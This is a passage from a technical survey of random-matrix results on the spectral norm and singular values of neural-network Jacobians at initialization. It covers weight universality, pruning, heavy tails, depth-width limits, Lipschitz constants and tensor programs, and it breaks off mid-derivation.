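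The published theorems do not prove that the spectral norm converges for smooth activations. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves freeness for any architecture with bounded slopes, but freeness determines only the bulk of the spectrum. Berlyand and colleagues prove convergence of the norm only for ReLU, and *Transforming Rank* assumes freeness for smooth activations. Van Handel notes that, until recently, nearly all strong convergence results concerned independent matrices.

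Banna, Dabo and Merlevède (2026), in *Spectral Universality for Matrices with Non-Linear Correlated Entries*, bound the distance between the whole spectrum of a matrix with dependent entries, including its largest value, and the spectrum of a Gaussian matrix with the same covariances. Their examples include the outputs of a convolutional network for a batch of random inputs. The dependence in that matrix weakens as entries get farther apart, whereas each slope in a Jacobian depends on an entire row of weights.

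## Which weights and inputs the result covers

At fixed depth, the limit of ‖J‖ in a ReLU network depends on the weight distribution only through its variance, as long as the weights are nearly independent and none is too large. The norm can stay random if all the weights in a layer share a common component, if their distribution has heavy tails, or if several layers stay narrow. These results apply to one input at a time. Bounds that hold for every input at once are weaker, except when the network is far wider than its input.

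### Replacing the Gaussian weights

Dadoun and colleagues compare a product of matrices X_1, …, X_L, separated by independent random gates, with the same product for Gaussian matrices G_1, …, G_L. The entries of both have mean zero and variance 2/n. Their theorem says that the ratio of the two spectral norms tends to 1 in probability under either of two conditions:

- The entries are independent, and r log⁴ n → 0, where r is the root-mean-square size of the largest entry in any layer.
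- The entries are Gaussian, and the correlation between any two entries in a layer is much smaller than n^(−3/2)/log n.

The first condition covers, for example, weights spread uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n).

The proof replaces one layer at a time. If we hold every other layer fixed, the product has the form UXV before the replacement and UGV after it, where U contains the layers above and V the layers below. We can write UXV as a sum of n² independent matrices, one for each entry of X. Each is small if that entry is small and the norms of U and V are bounded. A theorem of Brailovskaya and van Handel then says that the norm of such a sum is close to the norm of a Gaussian matrix with the same covariances. With high probability, the two norms differ by at most a constant times

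‖U‖ ‖V‖ [ √(log n / n) + (r log⁴ n)^(1/6) + r^(1/2) log n ].

The condition on the largest entry comes from the middle term. The total error from the L replacements vanishes as n grows, but its constant grows exponentially with depth, so the theorem applies only at fixed depth.

The bound is far too loose to be informative about real networks. Even for Gaussian weights, r log⁴ n is about 500 at width 1,000 and falls below 1 only at widths of hundreds of trillions. The theorem identifies which features of the weights matter in the limit, but simulations are needed to show how wide a network must be for the limit to be accurate.

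### When independent gates are a fair assumption

In a real network, the gates depend on the weights. Hanin and Nica use a sign-flip argument to show that this dependence does not affect the singular values of J if the weights are independent and have finite moments and a continuous symmetric distribution. The universality theorem therefore applies to actual ReLU networks with such weights. For other weights, treating the gates as independent is an approximation.

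Dadoun and colleagues tested this approximation on 1,000 Gaussian networks with 30 layers of width 100. Three gates chosen from layer 10 were each open about half the time and showed no correlation, as the exact result requires. They also compared the share of positive weights in a layer with the share of open gates and saw no clear relationship, although there should be a correlation of about 0.36. The activations entering the layer are never negative, so a neuron with more positive weights is more likely to be active. This dependence doesn't affect the result, because it involves only the signs that the argument removes.

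### Pruned networks

Pruning sets some weights to zero to save memory and computation. If it removes each weight independently with probability s, the variance of the entries falls from 2/n to 2(1 − s)/n. This multiplies the signal at every layer by (1 − s)^(1/2), and ‖J‖ by (1 − s)^(L/2). Multiplying the remaining weights by (1 − s)^(−1/2) restores the variance. Dadoun and colleagues prove that it also restores the limit of ‖J‖ if the fraction of weights kept, 1 − s, is much larger than (log⁹ n)/n.

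Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first. The remaining weights are larger in magnitude than average, so the variance falls by less than under random pruning at the same sparsity, and a smaller correction is enough. For Gaussian weights, we can calculate the correction at any sparsity from the share of the original variance that the remaining weights account for.

| Share of weights removed | Rescaling factor, random pruning | Rescaling factor, magnitude pruning | Change in ‖J‖ over 10 layers without rescaling, random | Same, magnitude |
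|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.04 | 0.031 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 1.51 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.016 |
| 99% | 10 | 3.44 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

After the smallest 90% of weights are removed, using the factor for random pruning would inflate ‖J‖ about 1,600 times over ten layers. Dadoun and colleagues give a formula for magnitude pruning that is accurate only when almost all weights are gone. At 90% pruning, it gives a factor of 1.72 instead of the exact 1.51, an error that multiplies ‖J‖ by 3.6 over ten layers.

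The experiments used networks of width 256 and inputs from MNIST. After random pruning without rescaling, ‖J‖ was unstable as depth increased. Rescaling made it behave as in an unpruned network until sparsity reached 99%. With magnitude pruning, the norm was stable only with that method's own rescaling factor. Rescaling also improved the test accuracy of randomly pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

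The theorem cannot explain why random pruning fails at 99% sparsity, because its condition cannot be met at width 256 at any sparsity, since (log⁹ n)/n exceeds 1 until n is over ten trillion. There is still reason to expect problems at 99%, because each neuron keeps only 2.6 incoming weights on average, and some keep several times as many. The rows of the weight matrix then have very different lengths, and the norm of a matrix is at least the length of its longest row. Dadoun and colleagues expect the true limit on sparsity to be less strict than the one they prove.

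### A number shared by all the weights

Correlated weights can arise when a network starts from an earlier training run or from an initialization based on data. Dadoun and colleagues simulate a simple case by adding the same random number to every weight in a layer:

W_ij = (independent Gaussian weight) + η w,

where w is Gaussian with variance 2/n, drawn once for the layer. The correlation between any two weights is η²/(1 + η²), or about η² when η is small.

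The added matrix has all its entries equal to ηw, so it has rank one and norm n η|w|. Writing w = √(2/n) z, with z a standard Gaussian, makes this norm

θ = η √(2n) |z|.

The independent part has norm close to 2√2 ≈ 2.83. By the rule for rank-one additions used earlier, rescaled to weights of variance 2/n, the shared part creates an outlier if θ > √2, which means

|z| > 1/(η√n).

If η is much smaller than n^(−1/2), then θ tends to zero and the limit of the norm does not change. If η = n^(−1/2), an outlier appears whenever |z| > 1, which happens in about 32% of draws at any width. The norm of W then stays random because it depends on a single Gaussian number, z, which does not average out. At η = 2n^(−1/2), the norm is above 5.1 in about a tenth of draws.

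The gates also stop being independent at this scale. The activations are never negative, so the shared number moves every pre-activation in the layer in the same direction, by about η z √(n/π) standard deviations. For width 100 and η = 0.1 this is 0.56z, which correlates the gates only slightly. For η = 0.9 it is 5.1z, and most draws of z open or close nearly all the gates together. In Dadoun and colleagues' plots of both cases at width 100, independence still looked like a good approximation for η = 0.1 but clearly failed for η = 0.9.

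The paper's theorem requires much smaller correlations than this example needs. Under its condition, η must be well below n^(−3/4), with a further logarithmic factor. At width 256 that bound is 2^(−6), or roughly 2^(−7) with the logarithm. The paper's text instead gives 2^(−4), which does not follow from the theorem. That value equals n^(−1/2), the scale at which the rank-one calculation predicts a change. In the simulations at width 256, ‖J‖ for η = 2^(−8) and 2^(−7) stayed close to its value for independent weights, especially up to 40 layers. Both criteria predict this result, since an outlier at these values would need |z| > 8, so the simulations do not show which criterion is more accurate. The theorem may have to be stricter because it covers every pattern of correlations of a given size, including but not limited to the shared number in this example.

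### Heavy-tailed weights

Suppose the weights are independent with variance 2/n, but large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. Let the probability that √n times a weight exceeds t in size fall like t^(−α), with α > 2 so that the variance is finite. The largest of the n² weights in a layer then has size of order

n^(2/α − 1/2).

This tends to zero if α > 4, fast enough to satisfy the condition of Dadoun and colleagues. If α < 4, it grows with the width, and so does ‖W‖, because a matrix's norm is at least the size of its largest entry. The threshold α = 4 matches the Bai–Yin theorem's requirement of a finite fourth moment.

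Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has α = 3. At width 1,000, the largest weight in a layer drawn from this distribution is below 2.5 in about a tenth of draws and above 7.1 in another tenth. A Gaussian weight matrix with the same variance has norm 2.83. The ratio between the upper and lower thresholds is 2.8 at every large width, so the largest weight is not self-averaging. When the largest weight dominates the norm, the norm is not self-averaging either. In a network, only the large weights between two active neurons matter, because an inactive neuron at either end blocks the path.

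These rare entries barely affect most of the singular values of W, and the limiting distribution of the singular values requires only that the entries have finite variance. A heavy-tailed network can therefore have the predicted histogram of singular values but an unpredictable norm.

### Layers that stay narrow

The convergence theorem of Berlyand and colleagues requires every layer's width to stay proportional to n. This is awkward for autoencoders, which usually compress their input to far fewer neurons.

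Hanin and Nica's results show what a narrow layer does to a fixed input direction. In a critical ReLU network with layer widths n_1, …, n_L and Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the squared stretch is approximately Gaussian with variance

5 (1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_L).

If one layer keeps a width of 20 while the others grow, the variance tends to 5/20 = 0.25. The stretch of a given direction then typically varies by about 25% from draw to draw.

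The spectral norm behaves differently. Suppose the input and output have width n and a single layer keeps a fixed width m. The weights entering that layer send an n-dimensional space to m dimensions, and the weights leaving it lead back to n dimensions. In the limit, both steps treat all m coordinates equally, so each open gate in the narrow layer contributes one nonzero singular value, and all of these have nearly the same size:

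‖J‖ ≈ √(2n/m).

The mean squared singular value is 2/m times the random number of open gates, and its relative variance is 1/m. But the norm, which is the largest singular value, is nearly deterministic. It is close to √(2n/m) unless every gate is closed, which happens with probability 2^(−m).

This no longer works with two narrow layers. The Jacobian from one to the other has fixed dimensions, so it stays random, which keeps the norm of the whole product random too.

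### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. Its weight matrix is therefore mostly zeros, with the filter's few weights repeated many times. The repeated entries are perfectly correlated, which violates the assumption of weak correlations. Dadoun and colleagues prove their results only for fully connected networks.

The theorem of Banna and colleagues on dependent entries does not fill this gap. It compares the matrix with a Gaussian one that has the same covariances. These can change the norm, so the theorem does not recover the limit for independent weights. It also requires bounded entries. In its convolutional example, the filters are fixed and only the inputs are random, which is the opposite of a Jacobian at initialization.

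Enlarging the input to a layer with random filters doesn't necessarily make the norm of its weight matrix more predictable. For example, take a layer with one channel and a filter of two independent Gaussian weights a and b, applied around a ring with an even number of positions. The norm is |a| + |b|, with a relative variance of 0.29, whatever the length of the ring. For the norm to become more predictable, the number of channels has to grow. With many channels, each filter weight becomes a large random matrix, and the layer acts on each spatial frequency like a Gaussian matrix whose size is the number of channels.

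### One input and every input

The limit of ‖J‖ holds at any nonzero input chosen without looking at the weights, and at many such inputs at once. For Gaussian weights, the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially in n, so a wide enough network has nearly the predicted norm at all 60,000 MNIST training images. This argument does not cover an input found by searching for where the network is most sensitive.

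Berlyand and colleagues prove a bound for all inputs to a ReLU network without biases. When all layers have width n, it says that with high probability, every input x_0 of length 1 with nonnegative entries satisfies

‖x_L‖ ≤ (σ_w (L − 1 + √2)/L + ε)^L

for any fixed ε > 0, once n is large enough. For deep networks and small ε, the right side is about 1.5 σ_w^L. If σ_w² < 1 and the network is deep enough, it therefore shrinks every input, and feeding the output back in repeatedly leads to zero from any starting point. At a single input, the corresponding threshold for ‖J‖ approaches σ_w² = 2. For ten layers with σ_w² = 1.5, a typical input shrinks to about a quarter of its length, while the uniform bound allows some input to grow elevenfold.

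Berlyand and colleagues write the output length as a product of L gains, one per layer. Each gain depends on the direction of the signal entering the layer and the direction leaving it. Since the input determines all these directions, maximizing over the input is hard. They instead let every direction vary freely, which can only increase the maximum, and compare the result with a simpler Gaussian process whose maximum they can calculate. The resulting bound on the maximum may be very loose, so σ_w² = 1 is only a lower bound on the true threshold for shrinking all inputs. For leaky ReLU with slope α on negative inputs, the proven threshold is lower, σ_w² = 2/(3 + α²).

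The bound is also weaker than a bound on ‖J‖. It controls only the stretch of each input along its own direction and does not imply that the distance between every pair of inputs shrinks.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs. For a network with one output, it equals the largest gradient length over all inputs where the gradient exists. Researchers study it partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's output.

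*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and n_0 inputs. It scales the first and last layers differently from the convention used here, so its constants must be multiplied by √(2/n_0). After this conversion, when the width and input dimension are both large, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer lies with high probability between two positive numbers that depend on neither. For deeper networks, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound includes a factor of (3√2)^L, which is about two million for ten layers.

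Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for very wide networks without biases. In the same scaling, the Lipschitz constant is of order

√(ln(eL)),

with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. The gradient at a single input has length close to √2 at every fixed depth. Searching over all inputs therefore raises it only by a factor that grows as the square root of a logarithm.

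The growth occurs because the gradient of a critical ReLU network changes quickly with the input, over angles of order 1/L. The unit sphere in n_0 dimensions contains roughly L^(n_0) directions that far apart, and the gradients at these directions behave somewhat like independent random draws. Among L^(n_0) independent Gaussian vectors with entries of variance 2/n_0, the longest has length of order √(ln(eL)). Dirksen and colleagues prove the lower bound using finite differences of the network over distances of order 1/L. For the upper bound, they count how many gates can change between nearby inputs.

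The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times n_0 L⁶ ln(eL). For MNIST's 784 inputs and three hidden layers, this is about 1.2 million neurons per layer, before multiplying by the unspecified constant. This requirement excludes the autoencoders of Berlyand and colleagues, where n_0 = n.

The result is weaker for networks with biases. Biases have little effect far from the origin, so a network with biases has a Lipschitz constant at least as large as that of the same network without them. For a fixed symmetric bias distribution with bounded density and thin enough tails, the upper bound becomes of order √L + √(ln n), where L is the depth. It remains open whether the √L term is necessary or comes from the proof.

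An attacker on an image classifier may change every pixel by a small amount ε. Dirksen and colleagues show that, without biases, the largest resulting change in the output is of order ε√(n_0 ln(eL)). The factor √n_0, where n_0 is the input dimension, appears because n_0 changes of size ε make a perturbation of length ε√n_0.

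## When depth grows with width

In the fixed-depth theorems, each layer contributes an error of about n^(−1/2), and L independent errors of that size add up to about √(L/n). This total vanishes as n grows if L stays fixed, as in the theorem of Dadoun and colleagues, but not if L grows in proportion to n. In that joint limit, a critical ReLU network stretches any given direction by a factor that stays random however wide the network is.

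### One direction through many layers

Take a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and σ_w² = 2, and follow a fixed unit vector u through its Jacobian. The equality proved by Hanin and Nica lets us treat the gates as fair coin flips, independent of the weights. Suppose the layers below layer l have turned u into a vector with direction v. Whatever v is, W_l v consists of n independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, so layer l multiplies the squared length by

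X_l = (2/n) Σ_i ξ_i g_i²,

where ξ_i is the gate of neuron i and g_i is a standard Gaussian. The distribution of X_l does not depend on v, so the L factors are independent. Each term 2ξg² has mean 1 and mean square 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, which gives X_l mean 1 and variance (6 − 1)/n = 5/n.

The squared stretch ‖Ju‖² is the product of these factors, and its logarithm is a sum of L independent terms. When X is close to 1, log X ≈ (X − 1) − ½(X − 1)², so each term has variance of about 5/n and mean of about −5/(2n). By the central limit theorem,

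log ‖Ju‖² is approximately Gaussian with mean −5L/(2n) and variance 5L/n.

‖Ju‖² follows a log-normal law. At width 256 and depth 100, its logarithm has variance 1.95. Its mean is exactly 1, but its median is about 0.38. This gap builds up over many layers, since each layer contributes a factor that typically differs from 1 by only 14%.

Hanin and Nica prove the law for the same weight distributions as they do their equality. Apart from its variance, the weight distribution matters only in the first layer, where its fourth moment adds a term of order 1/n. When all layers have equal width, their bound on the error is an unspecified constant times (L/n²)^(1/5). This factor is 0.27 in the example, so the bound guarantees little there. Expanding the logarithm one order further is more reassuring, because it changes the variance only from 1.95 to 1.98 and the mean by less than 0.01.

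Li, Nica and Roy (2022) derive the same law in *The Neural Covariance SDE* by treating the layer number divided by n as time. The squared length of the signal then follows geometric Brownian motion, whose distribution at time L/n is the log-normal law.

### Mean and typical values

The table gives the distribution of ‖Ju‖² under this law. The mean is 1 in every row.

| L/n | Variance of log ‖Ju‖² | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Draws above the mean |
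|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.67 | 40% |
| 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.063 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0047 | 0.082 | 1.4 | 13% |

As L/n grows, a few draws with very large stretch keep the mean at 1 while most draws shrink. In the third row (width 256, depth 100), about 8% of draws contribute half of the mean. Changing the weight variance cannot correct both the mean and the median. Raising σ_w² from 2 to 2.02 would bring the median back to 1, but the mean would rise to 2.7.

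The mean squared singular value also stops being self-averaging, even though it averages over n directions. Let F be the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian up to some layer, and S the sum of their fourth powers. Averaging over the weights and gates of the next layer changes

F² into (1 + 1/n) F² + (4/n) S, and S into (1 + 3/n) S + (2/n) F².

Both start from the identity matrix, with F = S = n. Solving the recursion and letting L and n grow with L/n = r gives the relative variance of the mean squared singular value:

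(e^(5r) + 2e^(−r))/3 − 1.

For small r this is close to r, so it vanishes in the fixed-depth limit. At r = 0.39 it is 1.8.

### The sum of reciprocal widths

If the layers have different widths, 1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … replaces L/n. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) identified this sum over the hidden layers as the control parameter for ReLU networks. The mean square of each entry of J is exactly 1/n_0 at any width and depth, where n_0 is the number of inputs, but the mean fourth power grows exponentially with the sum. For Gaussian weights, Hanin's lower and upper bounds on the mean fourth power have exponents of ½ and 18 times the sum, and the log-normal law's exponent of 5 times the sum lies between them.

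For a fixed number of layers and neurons, the sum of reciprocal widths is smallest when all layers have equal width. Twenty hidden layers of 200 neurons have a sum of 0.10, while alternating layers of 100 and 300 have 0.13. If depth increases without end, the sum stays bounded only if later layers widen fast enough. It stays bounded when layer j has width j², for example, but not when layer j has width 100j.

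Hanin also considers how much the squared entries vary within one Jacobian. The average of this variance over draws is exponential in the sum too, but the growth comes from differences in overall scale between draws. If J has M entries, the relative variance among their squares is at most M − 1 at any depth, because the mean square of M nonnegative numbers is at most M times the square of their mean. The exponential average therefore does not imply that the entries of a typical Jacobian differ by exponentially large factors.

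In an experiment that the paper reprints, Hanin and David Rolnick trained fully connected ReLU networks of various shapes on MNIST, 100 times each, and recorded how many passes through the data it took to reach 20% accuracy. The sum of reciprocal widths predicted this number well. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy on MNIST, so the experiment measures how soon learning begins rather than the final accuracy.

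### The growth rate at fixed width

If the width stays fixed and only the depth grows, the spread of ‖Ju‖ keeps increasing, but the growth rate per layer, (1/L) log ‖Ju‖, converges. By the law of large numbers, it tends to half the mean of log X_l, or about −5/(4n). The standard deviation of this rate at depth L is about √(5/(4nL)), which is small compared with the limit only when L is much larger than n.

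Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that, for products of independent random matrices under general conditions, (1/L) log ‖J‖ also converges to a fixed number, the top Lyapunov exponent. To see why it equals the rate for a single direction, let v_1 be the unit vector that J stretches most. Then

‖J‖ |u·v_1| ≤ ‖Ju‖ ≤ ‖J‖.

With Gaussian weights, v_1 is equally likely to point in any direction, so |u·v_1| is typically about n^(−1/2) at every depth. The logarithms of ‖J‖ and ‖Ju‖ therefore differ by at most about ½ log n, which becomes negligible when divided by L.

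The left-hand inequality also limits the norm at finite depth. Averaging its logarithm shows that the geometric mean of ‖J‖ is at most about

1.9 √n e^(−5L/(4n)).

At width 256, the norm is 18.5 for 100 layers and 0.23 for 1,000 layers, while the fixed-depth limit predicts 23 and 74. At critical initialization, the norm thus grows like √L if the width goes to infinity first and decays exponentially if the depth goes to infinity first. The exponential growth rates hardly differ, however. Berlyand and colleagues get a rate of zero when they take the width to infinity first, compared with −5/(4n) at finite width n.

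In an infinitely deep ReLU network, some layer eventually has all its gates closed, and J becomes zero. At width 256 this has probability 2^(−256) per layer, so it has no practical importance. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, rule this out by requiring at least r open gates in every layer. They prove that each of the r largest singular values then has its own Lyapunov exponent, and give a formula for these exponents. When r is well below n/2 and σ_w² = 2, the k-th exponent is close to ½ log(1 − 2k/n) for k below r.

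They also calculate how the expected rate differs from the exponent at finite depth. For the largest singular value, the correction is the average of −log |u·v_1| divided by L, which produces the factor 1.9 √n above. The printed theorem gives it the opposite sign, which cannot be right because ‖J‖ is never smaller than ‖Ju‖.

### How the singular values separate

Because the exponents differ, the ratio of each singular value to the one above it goes to zero as depth grows. Near the top of a ReLU spectrum, neighbouring exponents differ by about 1/n, so every n additional layers reduce the ratio by a factor of about e once the network is deep enough. Complete separation needs a depth well beyond the width, but Haas and colleagues observe related effects earlier. They compare the most-stretched output directions of the whole product with those of its later half, using a score that is 1 when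 the two sets match in order. For products of width-128 Gaussian matrices without gates, the score rises from 0.26 at two layers to 0.49 at ten and 0.84 at twenty.

The overall shape of the spectrum depends much less on how depth and width grow. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, prove that if each squared singular value of a product of L matrices is raised to the power 1/L, the results become uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as L and the width n both grow, at any relative rate. Tucci found the same distribution by taking the width to infinity first. The theorem covers matrices whose independent entries have mean zero, variance 1/n, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density, but it does not cover products that include gates.

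The proof uses the fact that the product of the k largest singular values is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a k-dimensional volume. Hanin and Jiang show that a fixed k-dimensional subspace gives nearly the same growth rate as the one stretched most, so the proof does not need to maximize over subspaces. The logarithm of the fixed subspace's stretch factor is a sum over layers and concentrates around its mean.

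Taking the L-th root means that this result barely constrains the spectral norm. At 100 layers, the L-th root of a squared norm of 540 is 1.065, and that of 0.04 is 0.97. Both are close to 1, so the theorem is compatible with a norm of 23 or of 0.2.

### Three regimes for the largest singular value

For products of complex Gaussian matrices, we know how the largest singular value fluctuates at every ratio of depth to width. In *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2018) proved the following results for products of L independent n × n matrices of this kind, as L and n both go to infinity.

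| Depth relative to width | Size of the fluctuations of log ‖J‖² | Their distribution |
|---|---|---|
| L/n → 0 | (L/n)^(2/3) | Tracy–Widom |
| L/n → a positive constant | Order 1 | A new family that depends on the constant |
| L/n → ∞ | √(L/n) | Gaussian |

In the first regime, where depth grows more slowly than width, ‖J‖² stays close to eL if the matrix entries have variance 1/n. This is the fixed-depth value for a deep linear network, so the fixed-depth formula remains accurate for these matrices even as depth grows.

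Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, derived the same transition less rigorously and explained its cause. Near the top of the spectrum, the logarithms of neighbouring squared singular values have means about L/n apart, and each fluctuates by about √(L/n), so the ratio of fluctuation to spacing is √(n/L). When L is much larger than n, the singular values are far apart and their logarithms behave like independent Gaussians. When L is much smaller than n, the fluctuations would make the singular values overlap, and their mutual repulsion produces the statistics of a single random matrix. For the j-th smallest singular value the ratio is √(j/L), so as L grows, the smallest singular values separate long before the largest do.

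They expect the same behaviour for many other products. To test this, they simulated 250 factors of size 30 × 30, using three kinds of matrices: Gaussian matrices, matrices with a few discrete values, and matrices that each share a random part with the previous factor. They interpret the results as supporting a common formula, within a statistical error of about 10%. These simulations concern the middle of the spectrum, so they are only indirect evidence about the norm.

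No corresponding theorem covers real ReLU networks, and their gates should change the first regime. The number of open gates varies from layer to layer, which by the earlier calculation makes log ‖J‖² fluctuate by about √(L/n) when L is much smaller than n. These fluctuations are larger than (L/n)^(2/3), so the Tracy–Widom fluctuations would be hard to see. In much deeper networks, the norm follows the log-normal law of a single direction, and log ‖J‖² fluctuates by √(5L/n).

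### Expansions in L/n

Another approach starts from the infinite-width limit and adds corrections. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Hanin, does this with methods from the physics of systems with many weakly interacting parts. Each layer of a finite network adds a correction of order 1/n to the Gaussian process, and these corrections accumulate. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes the result as an expansion in L/n and the infinite-width limit as an unstable fixed point, meaning that small departures from a Gaussian distribution grow from layer to layer.

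The kurtosis of an output shows how the expansion works and when it fails. Given the last hidden layer, the output of a critical ReLU network without biases is Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the squared length of that layer's activations. Its kurtosis over all draws is therefore

3(1 + 5/n)^L = 3(1 + 5L/n + …).

At width 1,000 and depth 50, the exact value is 3.85 and the first-order expansion gives 3.75. At width 256 and depth 100, the exact value is 20.8 and the expansion gives 8.9. The first-order expansion is accurate only when 5L/n is small, which is a stricter condition than L/n < 1.

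The exact formula applies only to ReLU, while the expansion also works for activations such as tanh, for several inputs, and for some effects of training. Roberts and Yaida include no comparisons with simulated networks, but they write that they checked all their formulas numerically.

### Shaping the activation function

A second problem for critical ReLU networks in the joint limit is that the correlation between any two inputs is 1 after a number of layers proportional to n. Li and colleagues simulated networks with 150 layers of width 150 and inputs with correlation 0.3. The correlations approached 1 even faster than the infinite-width recursion predicts. Random errors can push the correlation towards 1, but near 1 they become very small and rarely push it back.

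Their remedy is to make the activation function closer to linear as the network grows, which they call shaping. For a function with slope s_+ on positive inputs and s_− on negative ones, both near 1, the layer average changes the correlation c by about

((s_+ − s_−)²/2π) (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c).

If the two slopes differ by order n^(−1/2), the correlation changes by order 1/n per layer and by order 1 over n layers. Li and colleagues prove that a larger difference again drives the correlation to 1, while a smaller one makes the network linear in the limit.

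Random errors, like this drift, add up to order 1 over n layers. After each layer, the correlation is close to a sample correlation computed from n pairs of Gaussians, so its standard deviation is roughly (1 − c²)/√n. The correlation therefore follows a stochastic differential equation, which has both a drift and a random term, and its final value varies between draws of the weights.

The simulations of shaped networks used the same size and starting correlation, with slopes of 1 and 1 − n^(−1/2). Drift alone would take the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.38 in every network. Across 8,192 random draws, the correlation had a broad, skewed distribution. The stochastic equation matched this distribution closely.

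Shaping reduces the fluctuations in size but does not remove them. A nearly linear layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by a factor with variance 2/n instead of 5/n, so over L layers the variance of the logarithm of the squared length falls from 5L/n to 2L/n. At width 256 and depth 100, this variance is still 0.78, and the median squared stretch is 0.68 times the mean.

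## Tensor programs: one limit theorem for many architectures

Most of the results so far are about fully connected networks, and each new architecture would normally need a new proof. Greg Yang replaced these separate proofs with a single theorem. He writes a computation as a list of simple operations, called a tensor program, and gives rules for calculating the limit of any average over neurons. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) introduced the framework, and a series of papers titled *Tensor Programs* developed it. Every moment of the Jacobian's spectrum is such an average, so the rules determine the bulk of the spectrum, but they don't determine ‖J‖, which is a maximum over all directions.

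### Writing a network as a program

A program starts from random vectors of length n and random n × n matrices. In the compact form that Golikov and Yang (2022), in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs*, give, it builds new vectors and numbers with three operations:

- multiply a vector by one of the matrices or by its transpose;
- apply a function coordinate by coordinate to one or more earlier vectors;
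- average the coordinates of a vector, which gives a number that later functions can use.

A forward pass alternates the first two operations, h_l = W_l x_{l−1} and x_l = φ(h_l). If the input has a fixed number of entries, W_1 x_0 can serve as a starting vector because its n coordinates are independent Gaussians. The backward pass multiplies each layer's error vector by the slopes φ′(h_l), coordinate by coordinate, and then by W_lᵀ. Layer normalization needs the third operation because it rescales a vector using the vector's own mean and variance.

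Training steps also fit this form. A gradient step subtracts a multiple of e xᵀ/n from W, where x is the vector that entered the layer and e is the backpropagated error, scaled so that its coordinates have order 1. For any later vector y,

(W − η e xᵀ/n) y = W y − η (x·y/n) e.

The right side uses only the original matrix, one average and a coordinatewise combination. A program can therefore describe any fixed number of training steps without introducing new matrices. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), the fourth part of the series, uses this to calculate the function an infinitely wide network has learned at the end of training.

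### The rules and the master theorem

Each vector x in the program has a limiting random variable Z(x), which describes a typical coordinate. The starting vectors have known Gaussian limits. For a coordinatewise function, Z(φ(x, y)) = φ(Z(x), Z(y)). For a matrix product,

Z(Wx) = Gaussian part + correction.

The Gaussian parts of Wx and Wy have mean zero and covariance σ_w² E[Z(x) Z(y)]. They are independent of the Gaussian parts that come from other matrices, which here include Wᵀ. The correction is zero unless an earlier step in the computation of x used Wᵀ.

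The master theorem in *Tensor Programs III* states that for any vectors x_1, …, x_k in the program and any function ψ that grows no faster than a polynomial,

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(x_{1,α}, …, x_{k,α}) → E[ψ(Z(x_1), …, Z(x_k))]

with probability 1 as n → ∞. It assumes independent Gaussian weights of variance σ_w²/n and coordinatewise functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. These functions may be discontinuous, which allows the slope of ReLU. Layer widths may differ if their ratios stay fixed. The program itself must not change as n grows, so the depth, the number of inputs and the number of training steps are all fixed.

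Functions that take averages as arguments need more regularity. For example, let f(x; θ) equal 1 when θx ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise, and set θ = 1/n, where n is the width. If x has Gaussian coordinates, the average of f over them is 1 at every width, but substituting the limit θ = 0 gives 0. The theorem for programs with averages excludes such cases by limiting how abruptly the functions can change.

The rules also cover recurrent networks, which reuse their weights. For example, a tanh network can start from a random state v and apply the same matrix W at every step, so that h_1 = Wv and h_{t+1} = Wφ(h_t). The covariance between coordinates of h_1 and h_2 is σ_w² E[Z(v) φ(Z(h_1))], which is zero because Z(v) and Z(h_1) are independent with mean zero. The same argument applies to every later pair, so over any fixed number of time steps, the limit is the same as if a new matrix were drawn at each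 step. Adding the same input at every step would make the states correlated, and the rules can be used to compute that correlation.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof adds one matrix product at a time. Earlier products determine the values of W on certain vectors and of Wᵀ on others, which gives linear equations for the entries of W. Conditioned on these equations, W is still Gaussian. It has the same distribution as a known matrix plus an independent Gaussian matrix that acts on the remaining directions. Since the program has a fixed number of lines, the equations involve only a fixed number of the n directions, so nearly all the randomness of W remains when n is large.

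In the next product, the known matrix produces both the correction and the correlation with earlier products. The independent matrix produces new Gaussian coordinates, whose average converges by a law of large numbers. The formula for the known matrix could diverge if vectors that are linearly independent at every finite width became dependent in the limit, so the proof also has to rule this out. *Tensor Programs III* proves that this cannot happen in programs that do not feed averages back into their functions.

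### A matrix and its transpose

The correction appears in an autoencoder that encodes its input with W and decodes it with Wᵀ:

h = Wv, r = Wᵀφ(h).

Coordinate α of the output is r_α = Σ_β W_βα φ(h_β). The weight W_βα also appears inside h_β, which contains the term W_βα v_α. Let h′_β be h_β without that term. Expanding φ to first order gives

r_α ≈ Σ_β W_βα φ(h′_β) + v_α Σ_β W_βα² φ′(h′_β).

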